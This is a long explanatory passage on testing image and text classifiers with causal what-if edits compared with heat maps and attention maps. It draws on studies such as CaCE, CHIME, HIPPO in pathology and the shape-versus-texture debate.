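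A theory that is revised to fit every observation will always agree with past outputs, so that agreement is no evidence for it. Only its predictions for new inputs can show that it is wrong, which is why Müller and colleagues also require good predictions. An explainee working by hand can do the same by testing a revised hypothesis on images she didn't use to revise it. If she narrows "the top stroke matters" to "the top stroke matters unless there is a bar", she needs to try it on new sevens, with and without bars.

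CoBoT also uses a separate program, which ranks features by importance, to select the features in a box. A box may therefore predict the class correctly while including features that the classifier does not use. Rerunning the classifier with only one of those features changed at a time would help to reveal this.

Some hypotheses cannot be tested by rerunning the classifier. Suppose a classifier of tissue samples highlights certain regions, and a pathologist suspects that these regions are tumour. She can check by staining the sample and looking at it under a microscope. If the regions are healthy, her hypothesis is false. If they are tumour, her hypothesis is correct, but she still has to edit those regions and rerun the classifier to find out whether its output depends on them.

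## Features that occur together

Kitchens often contain both chairs and ovens. A classifier that recognises kitchens will therefore tend to give higher scores to pictures with chairs, even if the chairs make no difference to its output. An explainee who notices this pattern may suspect that the chairs affect the score.

Suppose the score for "kitchen" is 0.9 if an oven is visible and 0.1 if not, whatever else the picture shows. The explainee has 1,000 pictures of rooms, half of them with chairs. Ovens are visible in 90 per cent of the pictures with chairs and 30 per cent of those without.

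| | Oven visible | No oven visible | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 450 pictures | 50 pictures | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| No chair | 150 pictures | 350 pictures | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 |

The pictures with chairs score 0.48 higher on average. But if she erases the chair from any of them and reruns the classifier, the score stays at 0.9 if the picture has an oven and 0.1 if it doesn't.

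She could have discovered this without editing anything. The 600 pictures with an oven all score 0.9 and the other 400 all score 0.1, whether or not they show chairs. But she could make this comparison only if someone had recorded which pictures show ovens.

### Two meanings of "What if there were no chair?"

A photograph of a kitchen in which a large armchair hides the oven might score 0.1. If the explainee paints over the chair in the colours of the wall and floor, no oven appears and the score remains 0.1. If the photographer had moved the chair out of the room before taking the picture, the oven would have been visible and the score would have been 0.9. Both scores are answers to the question "What would the score be if there were no chair?"

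Painting over the chair changes nothing else in the picture, so the new score shows how the classifier responds to chairs. Carrying the chair out of the room also changes everything that depends on it, including its shadow, the cat asleep on it and the view of the oven. The new score then reflects both how the classifier responds to all these changes and how the rest of the room depends on the chair. Both cases count as interventions, because the definition requires only that features that don't depend on the chair stay the same.

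The difference of 0.48 is how much higher a score we should expect on learning that a picture contains a chair, which belongs to the level Pearl calls seeing. It doesn't answer either what-if question, because in most kitchens taking away a chair neither removes nor reveals an oven, so neither kind of change affects the score.

Kitchens are more likely than other rooms to have chairs, and more likely to have ovens, which raise the score. The kind of room is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together without either causing the other. A mediator is a feature through which another feature acts. In the photograph with the armchair, the view of the oven is a mediator, because the chair keeps the score low by blocking that view.

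Someone who works from records has to treat the confounder and the mediator differently. To estimate the effect of a change with consequences, she should compare pictures that have the same value of the confounder but let the mediator vary. If she compared only pictures with a visible oven, she couldn't find out that chairs sometimes hide ovens. To estimate the effect of a direct change, she should hold the mediator fixed too.

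### Observing a feature and setting it

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, tested whether a method for explaining classifiers could tell a cause from a feature that merely accompanies one. They trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. With enough pictures, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. The researchers measured the effect of a feature C on the output f as

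E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

the average output for images I after setting the feature to "present" in all of them, minus the average after setting it to "absent". For colour, with green as 1 and red as 0, the result was zero.

They also tried TCAV, which finds the direction in a network's internal values that corresponds to a concept and measures how often a small shift in that direction would raise a class's score. TCAV gave colour the highest possible value, 1.0, probably because colour and class were so strongly correlated.

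Recolouring a bar is easy, but changing a single feature of a photograph is harder. To measure how gender affects a classifier that recognises doctors, Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace every male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. In practice they use a generative model, and they acknowledge that it may have learned the same correlations as the classifier. For example, it may also add a car when it is used to add a bicycle.

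SHAP has two versions that differ in a similar way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one as forcing a feature to take a baseline value and the other as observing the feature's value. The choice matters for a picture with both a chair and an oven. The picture's score is 0.9, which is 0.32 above the average of 0.58 for all 1,000 pictures, and SHAP divides this difference between the two features. The forcing version assigns 0.32 to the oven and nothing to the chair.

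The observing version gives the chair some of the credit. Learning that a picture contains a chair raises the expected score from 0.58 to 0.82, a gain of 0.24. If we already know that the picture contains an oven, learning about the chair adds nothing. SHAP averages the two gains and assigns 0.12 to the chair, which leaves 0.20 for the oven.

Researchers disagree about whether to use forcing or observing. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend forcing for almost all purposes, because observing confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer observing for risk management, because forcing tests a model on combinations of values that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application.

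*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) describes a test on loans from that work. The researchers considered how far applicants could lower their predicted risk of default by setting a feature to its average value, and concluded that forcing better explains the model itself. The test does not cover applicants whose savings would fall if they paid off a debt.

### Looking for causes in records

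Sometimes nobody can edit a classifier's inputs, or the company that owns it releases only its predictions. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, look for causes in records of those predictions. They generated 5,000 images containing various combinations of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles affected the correct label, but circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were correlated with the label too.

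The researchers trained a network on these images and recorded its outputs. They then ran an algorithm called FCI on the outputs and a list of the shapes in each image, with the circles left off the list. FCI tests which features remain associated when others are held fixed, and identifies the causal arrangements that could produce that pattern. It classed the vertical bar as a possible cause of the output. It also found that the rectangle and the output shared an unrecorded common cause, which was the missing circle.

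This is an impressive result for an algorithm that had no information about circles. But Sani and colleagues judged it against how they had produced the labels, and the network agreed with those labels on only 81 per cent of new images. They did not erase the rectangles and rerun the network. They suggest checking such findings with realistic edits, and warn that records are often not enough to rule out a confounder.

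### From annotated pictures to what-if answers

*CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) combines records with human judgement to answer what-if questions, such as whether a classifier would still predict "kitchen" without the chair.

1. A program makes heat maps of the pictures. It adds random noise to a picture and measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel.
2. Crowd workers look at the highlighted regions and name the objects, colours, shapes and parts they see. In the experiments, 58 workers supplied 565 annotations for 275 pictures, with one worker per picture.
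3. The researchers arrange these features in a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One version uses a template in which an object affects the predicted class directly and also through its colour and shape. In the other, an algorithm infers the arrows from the annotations.
4. The researchers estimate the strength of each feature's effect by linear regression.
5. They use the fitted equations to answer what-if questions.

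For a classifier that recognises bedrooms, the equations are

y = a·p + b·m + ξ₁ and m = c·p + ξ₂.

Here y is the output, p is 1 if the picture shows a bed and 0 if not, m is 1 if it shows the colour red and 0 if not, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ stand for everything else. Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.4 and c is 0.5. If we remove the bed but keep the red, y falls by 0.3. If the red may change too, m falls by 0.5 and lowers y by another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total fall is 0.5, and 40 per cent of it comes through the colour. In one of the networks that Biswas and colleagues studied, most of the effect of a butter knife came through the colour bronze, while little of the effect of a teaspoon came through silver.

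To test the method, the researchers trained the networks Inception V3 and SqueezeNet on pictures of kitchen utensils in which they had planted misleading colours or shapes. They use the template to list the five strongest features per class, but only for Inception V3. The table shows the colours and shapes on those lists.

| Class | Planted colours | Colours found, with effects | Planted shapes | Shapes found, with effects |
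|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner cutlery | Black background, bronze cutlery | Light bronze 0.74, black 0.32, brown 0.18 | Rectangle | None |
| Fish slice | Green background, silver or black slice | Blue 0.47, gold 0.30 | Rectangle | Square 0.29 |
| Teaspoon | Yellow background, silver spoon | Green 0.46, yellow 0.43, bronze 0.22 | Rectangle, circle | Rectangle 0.17 |

Biswas and colleagues conclude that the method can uncover both kinds of bias, and that it uncovers colours more easily than shapes. However, while the method found both planted colours for the cutlery, it found only one for the teaspoons and none for the fish slices. The researchers had added a few contrasting pictures with blue backgrounds to the fish slices as noise.

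The first of two further tests on both networks checked whether pictures with a class's strongest features were more likely to be labelled correctly than pictures with its weakest ones. With the template, an average of 43 per cent of pictures met this criterion for Inception V3 and 57 per cent for SqueezeNet. With the algorithm, the figures were 37.5 and 49.8 per cent.

For the other test, the researchers searched the web for new pictures showing each class's strongest features. On average across three classes, the networks ranked the expected class first for 34 to 41 per cent of these pictures, and first or second for 68 to 74 per cent. If the networks could choose only among those three classes, random guessing would have scored about 33 and 67 per cent.

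The method uses the classifier to get the heat maps and predictions, but it answers what-if questions from the fitted equations, without removing a chair from a picture and rerunning the classifier. *CHIME* uses "intervention" to mean deleting arrows in the graph.

This avoids artefacts but makes the answers less reliable. A linear equation predicts scores inaccurately when features interact, as the two strokes of the plain 7 did in the example with four scores. An equation fitted to those scores would predict about 0.42 (0.98 − 0.565) for the 7 without its horizontal stroke, but rerunning the classifier gives 0.10.

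Missing confounders are a second source of error. If no worker had annotated the ovens in the 1,000 pictures of rooms, the regression would have given chairs an effect of 0.48. Even with the ovens annotated, the template might not prevent this error. It has no arrows between objects and no common cause for them, so it gives no reason to hold the oven fixed. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that networks are far from linear and that the annotated features may not be the ones a network uses. The method is therefore better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them. If it suggests that bronze may produce the label "dinner cutlery", a researcher can test this by recolouring the cutlery and rerunning the network.

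### A causal graph that makes the prediction

If the causal equations themselves make the prediction, they cannot differ from the model. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a tool in which a causal graph makes the prediction and users change the values of its nodes on the screen. In one graph, which predicts house prices, distance from the city and access to highways affect how industrial an area is. Industry and highway access affect property tax, and higher property tax lowers the price.

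When a user sets the property tax to 300, the program disconnects the arrows leading into the tax. Changing the amount of industry then has no effect on the tax, but the tax still affects the price. The user can cancel the setting with a click, and the program then calculates the tax from its causes again.

The same click switches between the two kinds of what-if question. Suppose one more unit of industry lowers the price by 0.2 directly and raises the tax by 0.5, and each unit of tax lowers the price by 0.6. Adding a unit of industry then lowers the price by 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 if the tax is free to change, but by only 0.2 if the user has fixed the tax.

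Hoque and Mueller compared a simplified version of the tool with SHAP's charts in a study of 18 people who had no expertise in machine learning. Both explained the same causal model. Participants had to reach a target, such as lowering a predicted house price from $35,000 to $25,000, with the fewest and smallest changes they could. Some variables could not affect the prediction because the variables through which they acted had fixed values. Participants changed such variables 5.68 times on average with SHAP and 3.00 times with the tool's graph. Some SHAP users suspected indirect effects and kept adjusting variables that the chart showed as having zero importance.

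The graph did not make them measurably more efficient overall. They made 10.21 changes in total with the graph and 12.74 with SHAP, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they took about as long with either.

The tool's answers are exact for its own model, but they hold for real houses only if the graph is right. In one scenario, the search algorithm links distance from the city with industry but cannot determine which affects the other, so an engineer has to choose the direction of the arrow. Hoque and Mueller note that confounders can distort the strengths of the arrows, and that more complex models may predict better. The approach also requires replacing the existing classifier, so it does not help a person who wants to understand the classifier that produced her result.

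### Models that can answer "What if they had smiled?"

*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, NeurIPS 2025) examines which models allow a definite answer to a what-if question when the only evidence is a record of features, images and predictions. It considers changes to one feature that can also change others. In its example, a model predicts whether a face is attractive. The features are gender, smiling and high cheekbones, and smiling makes the cheekbones look higher.

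One of their models predicts "attractive" if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. A photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones, so the prediction is "attractive". If we change only the smile, it stays the same because of the cheekbones. If the cheekbones may change too, we need to know how this man would have looked without the smile. In the records, 60 per cent of smiling people have high cheekbones, and 30 per cent of the others do. At least two accounts of faces fit these figures:

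- How a person's cheekbones look with a smile reveals nothing about how they look without one. The chance that this man's would still look high is then 0.3.
- Sixty per cent of people have a suitable bone structure, which always shows when they smile and shows in half of them when they do not. This man must have it, so the chance is 0.5.

Hwang and colleagues give 0.2 for the first account, but their stated probabilities give 0.3. The conclusion is the same either way. Both accounts imply the same records, so collecting more photographs of this kind cannot show which is right. Both also use the same rule for predicting attractiveness, so the uncertainty is entirely about faces.

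They prove that a model's answers are consistent if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W).

T is the set of features that the model uses, W is the set that the question changes, and ND(W) is the set that does not depend on the features in W. For the question about smiling, a model may use smiling and gender but not cheekbones. We can then estimate the man's gender from the photograph, set smiling to its new value and apply the model. This requires a list of the features that depend on smiling, but not the complete causal graph.

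A model that takes pixels as input never meets the condition, because the whole picture depends on whether the person smiled. Suppose one such model responds to the smile and another responds to a sparkle in the eyes that has accompanied every smile in the records. The two models have always made the same predictions. But if a cheerful person had kept a straight face, the sparkle might have remained, and then only the first model's prediction would have changed.

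The theorem concerns what we can infer from records. It doesn't rule out the reruns described so far, even though most image classifiers take in pixels, because a rerun on an edited image provides new evidence. Someone who edits only the mouth and reruns both models will see how they differ, but not how the rest of the face would have looked.

Models that give consistent answers are usually less accurate, because they have to do without some informative features. In an experiment with images of coloured digits, some images had a bar across the top, and the digit influenced whether the bar was there. The model that used the digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but estimates of how its prediction would change with a different digit were far from correct. A less accurate model that used only the digit and colour gave correct estimates. All the models gave correct estimates for a change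 of colour, since no other feature depended on colour.

Hwang and colleagues also trained models on photographs of celebrities. The model that used only smiling and gender consistently predicted that people would look more attractive if they smiled, whereas models that also used cheekbones often did not. They point out that the first result agrees with common sense. This agreement is weak support, because a faithful account of a classifier should also show when its behaviour contradicts common sense. The condition is most useful to people still choosing the features for a new model.

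### Auditing a classifier and deciding what to do

An auditor who wants to know what a classifier responds to should usually ask how the output changes when a feature is changed directly. Sani and colleagues recount a case in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", and one in a light-skinned hand "electronic device". When someone crudely recoloured the dark hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". The object was the same, so the test suggested that skin colour affected the label. Editing the photograph also avoided the need to work out what else might differ in a photograph of another person.

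Changing one feature alone can miss indirect discrimination. Suppose a bank's classifier ignores the entry for gender but lowers the score for career breaks, which are more common among women. Changing only the entry for gender would not affect the score. To detect the discrimination, the auditor would have to change the career break as well, or test it separately.

A person using a what-if question to decide how to act needs to include the other features that the action would change. Suppose a loan applicant scores 0.45 and needs 0.50. An extra $10,000 of income would add 0.10, so if he changes only that entry, the score rises to 0.55 and the bank's classifier grants the loan. But he would have to change jobs to earn the money, and the classifier subtracts 0.15 for less than a year in the current job, so his actual score would be 0.40.

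Bjøru and colleagues note that advice on how to obtain a different decision requires a reliable causal model. They say there is no automated way to verify the equations of such a model, which usually have to come from people who know the subject well. In their own experiment with photographs of faces, they used a language model to help decide which features affected which.

The applicant may not need a complete model, though. He can list the entries the new job would change, such as income, time in the job and perhaps address, then fill in a form with all the new values and have the bank rerun its classifier on it.

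## What-if tests compared with heat maps

Someone asking a what-if question must first suspect that a particular feature affects the output, such as a chair, a career break or the top stroke of a 7. A heat map can be made without such a guess, because a program colours every part of the image by its importance to the output. For the 7, the top stroke might be bright red and the rest of the image pale.

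This map shows the explainee where the classifier's evidence lies, but not whether the stroke's length, darkness or straightness matters, or how changing any of them would affect the score. A what-if answer gives a specific change and the direction and size of its effect. For example, erasing the stroke lowers the score for "7" from 0.98 to 0.15. *SCALE* (2026) describes the same limitation of heat maps for classifiers of microscope slides. The maps show where the evidence is but not which tissue features drive the decision.

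A heat map can suggest a hypothesis that a what-if test rejects. Someone who sees a stroke highlighted in red may infer that the classifier needs a long horizontal line. If the classifier instead responds to the corner at the right-hand end, erasing the left half of the stroke will leave the score high, even though the map highlighted the correct region.

Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainability Requires Interactivity* that the role of colour is especially hard to read from a heat map. They edited pictures of flowers to test a classifier that separates oxeye daisies from Californian poppies. Colour seemed to matter most, but the classifier still labelled one flower with a daisy's white petals and yellow centre "poppy", because the flower's form was closer to a poppy's. A heat map that marked the petals would look much the same whether the classifier responded to their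 colour or their form.

### What the colours measure

A saliency map, one of the oldest kinds of heat map, measures a pixel's importance by how much the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. This can be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. When the stroke of the 7 faded in four steps, the first step lowered the score by only 0.01. At that rate all four steps would have lowered it by 0.04, but they lowered it by 0.83. A saliency map of the original image would show the stroke as nearly unimportant, because a slightly paler stroke still leaves an obvious 7.

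Integrated gradients, a later method, adds up the effects of the small changes that lead from a chosen starting image to the original. If the starting image is the 7 without its stroke, the total is 0.01 + 0.07 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.83, which matches the what-if answer. But people usually start from a blank image, and the total then measures the effect of the whole figure.

Attention maps are common for microscope slides, which are too large for a classifier to process in one piece. A program cuts the slide into thousands of patches, and a network turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second network gives every patch a weight, called its attention, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest version, the result for the slide is

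s = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ,

where aᵢ is the attention to patch i and eᵢ is the evidence for a tumour in that patch, which can be negative. The attention map displays the a's and leaves out the e's.

Suppose a slide has three patches, and the classifier reports a tumour if s is above 2.

| Patch | Attention | Evidence | Attention × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tumour | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
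| Healthy tissue | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The sum s is 1.0, so the classifier misses the tumour. The fat is brightest on the map, although it adds nothing to the sum. If we remove it, the other two weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they again add up to 1, s becomes 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the classifier reports the tumour. The fat affected the result only by taking weight away from the tumour, which the map doesn't show.

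### Editing faces

Kirchler and colleagues compared heat maps with edits for a classifier that decides whether a person is smiling. The classifier was a ResNet18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, trained on photographs of celebrities. Its scores ran from −1 for "not smiling" to 1 for "smiling". The user tests a hypothesis by editing a face to reflect it and reading the new score.

The researchers edited the faces with StyleGAN2, a generative model that builds a face in layers from lists of numbers. A program searches for the numbers that best reproduce the photograph. The user then chooses reference faces that resemble the person in age, perceived gender and head position but differ in a feature such as skin tone or makeup. The user mixes the numbers for these faces into some of the layers. A large picture has up to 18 layers, so the interface lets the user adjust neighbouring layers together.

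The researchers applied four heat map methods to five photographs. The maps mainly highlighted the mouth and, to a lesser extent, the eyes, where people look to recognise a smile. Someone who saw only the maps would probably conclude that the classifier worked as it should, but the edits gave reason to doubt this.

| Edit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Closing an open mouth | The score for two faces hardly fell |
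| Adding a slight smile | One face flipped to "smiling" |
| Darkening the skin, in one case with the hair | An uncertain face became a confident "not smiling", a second moved the same way, and a third stayed a confident "smiling" |
| Brightening the picture and the skin | An uncertain face became "smiling" |
| Adding makeup | An uncertain face became a confident "smiling", a second moved slightly the same way, and a third moved the opposite way |

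The heat maps correctly marked the mouth as relevant, since adding a smile there flipped the classifier's output for a face. Closing a mouth doesn't necessarily remove a smile, because people can smile with their lips together. The edits are evidence against the narrower idea that the classifier needs an open mouth, and against the idea that it uses only the mouth and eyes. Kirchler and colleagues suggest that makeup matters because of the training photographs, in which women at public events may both wear makeup and smile more often than other celebrities.

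This demonstration used a few selected faces, so it does not show how often skin or makeup changes the output. The researchers could not always separate darker skin from dimmer light. In the face that became "not smiling", the eyes also grew a little, and the classifier was already very uncertain about that face, so a small disturbance might have been enough to change the output. A control edit, such as a change of background, would have helped show how easily the output changed.

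The researchers also tried an automatic edit. A program learned from labelled photographs how the numbers StyleGAN2 uses to generate a face differ between faces with and without makeup, then adjusted a face's numbers to match. Because makeup goes together with other features in such photographs, the edit also changed the face's shape and expression, so nobody could attribute the result to the makeup. Averaging over thousands of these edits would not remove the problem, because the expression could change in the same way each time. Someone who edits by hand can at least discard a face whose expression has changed, though Kirchler and colleagues concede that she may still see what she expects to see.

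### Adding and removing tissue

Many classifiers of microscope slides treat a slide as an unordered collection of patches, which can be any size, so a researcher can remove patches or add ones from another patient without leaving a hole to fill. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIPPO, a tool that makes these edits and reruns the classifier on the new collection.

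The edit leaves no black squares or blurred areas, but the new collection may still be unusual. Few real slides consist entirely of tumour, for example. HIPPO also cannot change anything smaller than a patch, which here is 128 micrometres wide, and it does not work for classifiers that use the positions of the patches.

The researchers tested six classifiers that detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Each used a different network, such as UNI or Phikon, to turn patches of a slide into numbers. The test set had 80 healthy slides and 49 with metastases. Because experts had outlined the tumours, the researchers could test whether a classifier would still report cancer if all the tumour were removed, and whether it would if only the tumour were left.

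The UNI classifier had labelled every original slide correctly. But among the 22 slides with larger metastases, it still reported cancer in 41 per cent after the researchers removed all the outlined tumour. When they also removed a band of tissue about a millimetre wide around the tumour, the figure fell to 14 per cent. The band had little effect on the other classifiers.

The researchers then added such bands, without the tumours, to healthy slides. Bands from 10 of the 49 slides made the UNI classifier report cancer, judged by its average output across the healthy slides. Bands from seven slides still did so when they began 256 micrometres outside the outline, which makes stray tumour cells at the edge a less likely explanation. Tissue near a tumour can change because of the tumour, so the classifier may have learned a real sign of cancer, but that sign would still be a poor reason to report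 a metastasis in tissue that contains none.

To test for missed small tumours, the researchers put a single patch of tumour into the 80 healthy slides, and into the 49 others after removing the tumours already there.

| Network used | Balanced accuracy on the original slides | Healthy slides where the patch was missed | Slides with tumour removed where the patch was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.000 | 33 of 80 | 25 of 49 |
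| Virchow2 | 0.959 | 24 of 80 | 18 of 49 |
| Phikon | 0.955 | 0 | 0 |
| REMEDIS | 0.949 | 0 | 0 |
| CTransPath | 0.885 | 28 of 80 | 32 of 49 |
| RetCCL | 0.769 | 0 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on slides with cancer and the accuracy on slides without it. The classifier with perfect balanced accuracy missed the patch in 41 per cent of the healthy slides. But every slide received the same patch, so the table shows how the classifiers respond to that piece of tumour and not to small tumours in general. When the researchers added increasing numbers of tumour patches from all 49 slides, UNI was the most sensitive and RetCCL the least. They also searched for the largest amount of tumour that a classifier would miss, and in some cases could add 1.5 square millimetres, or about 90 patches, without the classifier detecting cancer.

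### Attention maps put to the test

HIPPO can also test hypotheses suggested by attention maps. The CTransPath classifier had missed the cancer in one slide, and its attention lay mostly on fat. The researchers suspected that the fat had caused the error, and removing it corrected the output. They then added the same fat to the other slides with metastases, which flipped 11 of the 209 correct outputs from five classifiers. The fat therefore explained the error in the original slide but rarely caused errors in the others.

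In another experiment, the attention map wrongly suggested that the classifier relied on tumours. The researchers put a blue square on every healthy slide, to imitate a pathologist's pen mark, and trained a classifier on the altered collection. It labelled all the test slides correctly. In slides with cancer, its attention map highlighted the tumours, yet removing them did not change its output. The classifier had learned to label a slide as cancerous when it had no blue square. An attention map can't highlight a missing square, but someone who suspected the marker could add a blue patch to a cancerous slide and see whether the output changed.

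Attention also did not reliably show whether a patch raised or lowered the prediction. In tests of classifiers that predict patient survival, the researchers took slides with high predicted risk and removed the 1 per cent of patches with the most attention. The predicted risk rose in 102 of 256 breast cancer slides and 30 of 67 melanoma slides, so the removed patches had been lowering it in those slides.

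HIPPO's own search, which repeatedly selects the patch whose removal changes the output most, always found tissue that raised the risk. It also did better than attention on 38 brain tumour slides in which a classifier had missed a mutation. Removing the fifth of patches that the search selected corrected 76 per cent of these errors, compared with 16 per cent for the fifth with the most attention. The comparison favours the search, because it selects patches by the same effect that the researchers then measure. But the result still shows that the attention maps missed tissue that affected the output. In one slide, the two selections overlapped by 89 per cent, yet removing the search's selection raised the mutation score from 0.24 to 0.93, while removing the high-attention patches raised it only to 0.30.

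Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, tested attention maps on a larger scale and reached a similar conclusion. They used six kinds of heat map in 60 settings, which combined ten sets of slides with different classifiers. For each map, they removed the patches in order of importance, once from least to most important and once from most to least, and reran the classifier after every 1 per cent. The map's quality is the average output when the least important patches are removed first minus the average when the most important are removed first. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the quality is 0.6. A random map should get about 0.

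Attention maps were often little better than random ones. Three other methods did much better. The best on average feeds the classifier one patch at a time and uses the output as that patch's importance, so each value on the map is the answer to the question "What would the output be if this patch were the whole slide?" The researchers graded the maps by removing patches, which could have favored a method that also reruns the classifier on part of the slide. However, the other two methods also did well, and neither removes anything. These were integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the patches.

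### Later uses of HIPPO

Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses and edits as the way to test them. They used HIPPO on 14 classifiers that predict whether breast cancer is likely to return. Removing the tumour lowered the high-risk score in all of them, with effects ranging from 0.12 to 1.77 standard deviations. For seven classifiers, removing everything except the tumour made no statistically significant difference. They also found 120 patches, about 2 square millimetres of tissue in total, that raised the predicted risk of every slide to which they added them.

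A patch contains more than the feature being tested. In the original work on HIPPO, the researchers took patches with lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, from melanoma slides with low predicted risk and added them to slides with high predicted risk. The average risk score fell by 59 per cent, from 0.60 to 0.25. When they instead copied each high-risk slide's own lymphocyte patches a hundred times, the score fell by only about 21 per cent. One possible reason is that the patches from low-risk patients also carried other signs of low risk. Adding patches without lymphocytes from the same patients would be a suitable control edit.

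Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues try to avoid the problem in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (June 2026) by changing one feature within a patch. Their program describes the list of numbers for each patch as a combination of about 30 visual concepts from a set of roughly 10,000. A researcher can raise the value for "lymphocyte", leave the other concepts alone and rerun the rest of the classifier. A generative model draws the changed patch so that pathologists can check whether it shows more lymphocytes. This edit is more specific than adding whole patches, but it changes numbers inside the classifier and may put it in a state that no real tissue would produce.

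### Shape and texture

Different edits can also give conflicting results. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the surface of a chair. Image classifiers tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people named the one that supplied the shape. Many researchers concluded that these classifiers rely mainly on texture.

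In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy the classifier kept. They used 800 photographs and also tested 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

| Edit | Accuracy kept by a standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Smoothing away texture | 80 per cent |
| Shuffling the picture in a 3 × 3 grid, which breaks up the overall shape | 83 per cent |
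| Shuffling it in a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts | 28 per cent |

People kept 76 per cent of their accuracy with the 6 × 6 grid, and a ResNet-50 trained with more recent methods kept 62 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that classifiers of this kind depend mainly on the shapes of parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. They also found faults in the earlier edits, in which the chair's "texture" included its colour and pieces of its outline, and covered the background as well as the boat.

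The new edits have weaknesses too. By the researchers' own measures, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The classifier might have lost much more accuracy if all the texture had been removed. Shuffling also creates straight edges where the pieces meet, and these artefacts may disturb the classifier.

The two studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Geirhos and colleagues asked which feature a classifier follows when two conflict, and Burgert and colleagues asked how well it performs when one is weak. A classifier could follow texture in a conflict and still classify an ordinary photograph correctly without it. Like the tests of attention maps, the newer study suggests that a classifier may not depend on the most conspicuous feature.

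### What heat maps do better

A classifier that uses attention already computes the weights shown in a heat map, so making the map takes almost no extra computation. Finding influential tissue by rerunning the classifier can take much longer. To find the 100 most influential of 10,000 patches one at a time, a search like HIPPO's would need 10,000 reruns for the first patch, 9,999 for the second and so on, or nearly a million in total. A what-if question about a single region takes one rerun, but someone has to choose the region.

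A heat map works particularly well when the feature occupies its own place in the image. Kirchler and colleagues mention a classifier that recognised horses partly by the copyright notices on their photographs. A bright patch over the notice would make anyone suspicious. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a counterfactual explanation exposed a similar fault in a smile classifier. The output flipped when the search algorithm made a watermark more visible and left the mouth unchanged.

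Heat maps can also draw attention to features that nobody has thought to ask about. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues studied a classifier that uses slides of head and neck tumours to predict whether the patient has human papillomavirus (HPV). They used a type of heat map that had done well in their tests, took the tenth of patches it scored as most important in each slide, and counted the types of cell in those patches. The slides from patients with HPV fell into several groups.

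In one group, the important patches contained many immune cells within the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In another, they contained immune cells outside the tumour, and all the slides came from the tonsils. HPV tumours often grow there, so the classifier may have recognised the part of the body instead of the virus. A pathologist could test this by removing the tissue outside the tumour and rerunning the classifier.

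A third group consisted mostly of tumour cells. In five of its slides, a pathologist found none of the usual signs of HPV and several signs that it was absent, but the patients had the virus. The classifier may have detected a pattern that pathologists do not know. Nobody could have started with a what-if question about this pattern, because it has no name. Removing the highlighted patches would show whether the output depends on them, but someone would still have to work out what the patches have in common, much as crowd workers did when they named the highlighted regions for *CHIME*.

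## Text classifiers and language models that answer for themselves

Most features of a text already have names, because a text consists of words. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses a short restaurant review as an example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a classifier that predicts ratings from one to five stars gives this review four, and the explainee suspects that the remark about the waiter lowered the rating by one star. To test this, she can delete a word, replace it or rewrite the passage.

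| Edit | Edited review | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "rude" | Excellent lobster and decor, but waiter. | The grammar breaks, and "but" still suggests a complaint |
| Delete the whole remark | Excellent lobster and decor. | The review is shorter and has no "but" |
| Replace "rude" with "friendly" | Excellent lobster and decor, but friendly waiter. | "But" no longer makes sense |
| Rewrite the remark | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | "But" has become "and" |

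The broken grammar would not affect a program that adds up one weight per word, but it might affect a neural network that processes words in context, just as black squares on photographs affected the ResNet-50.

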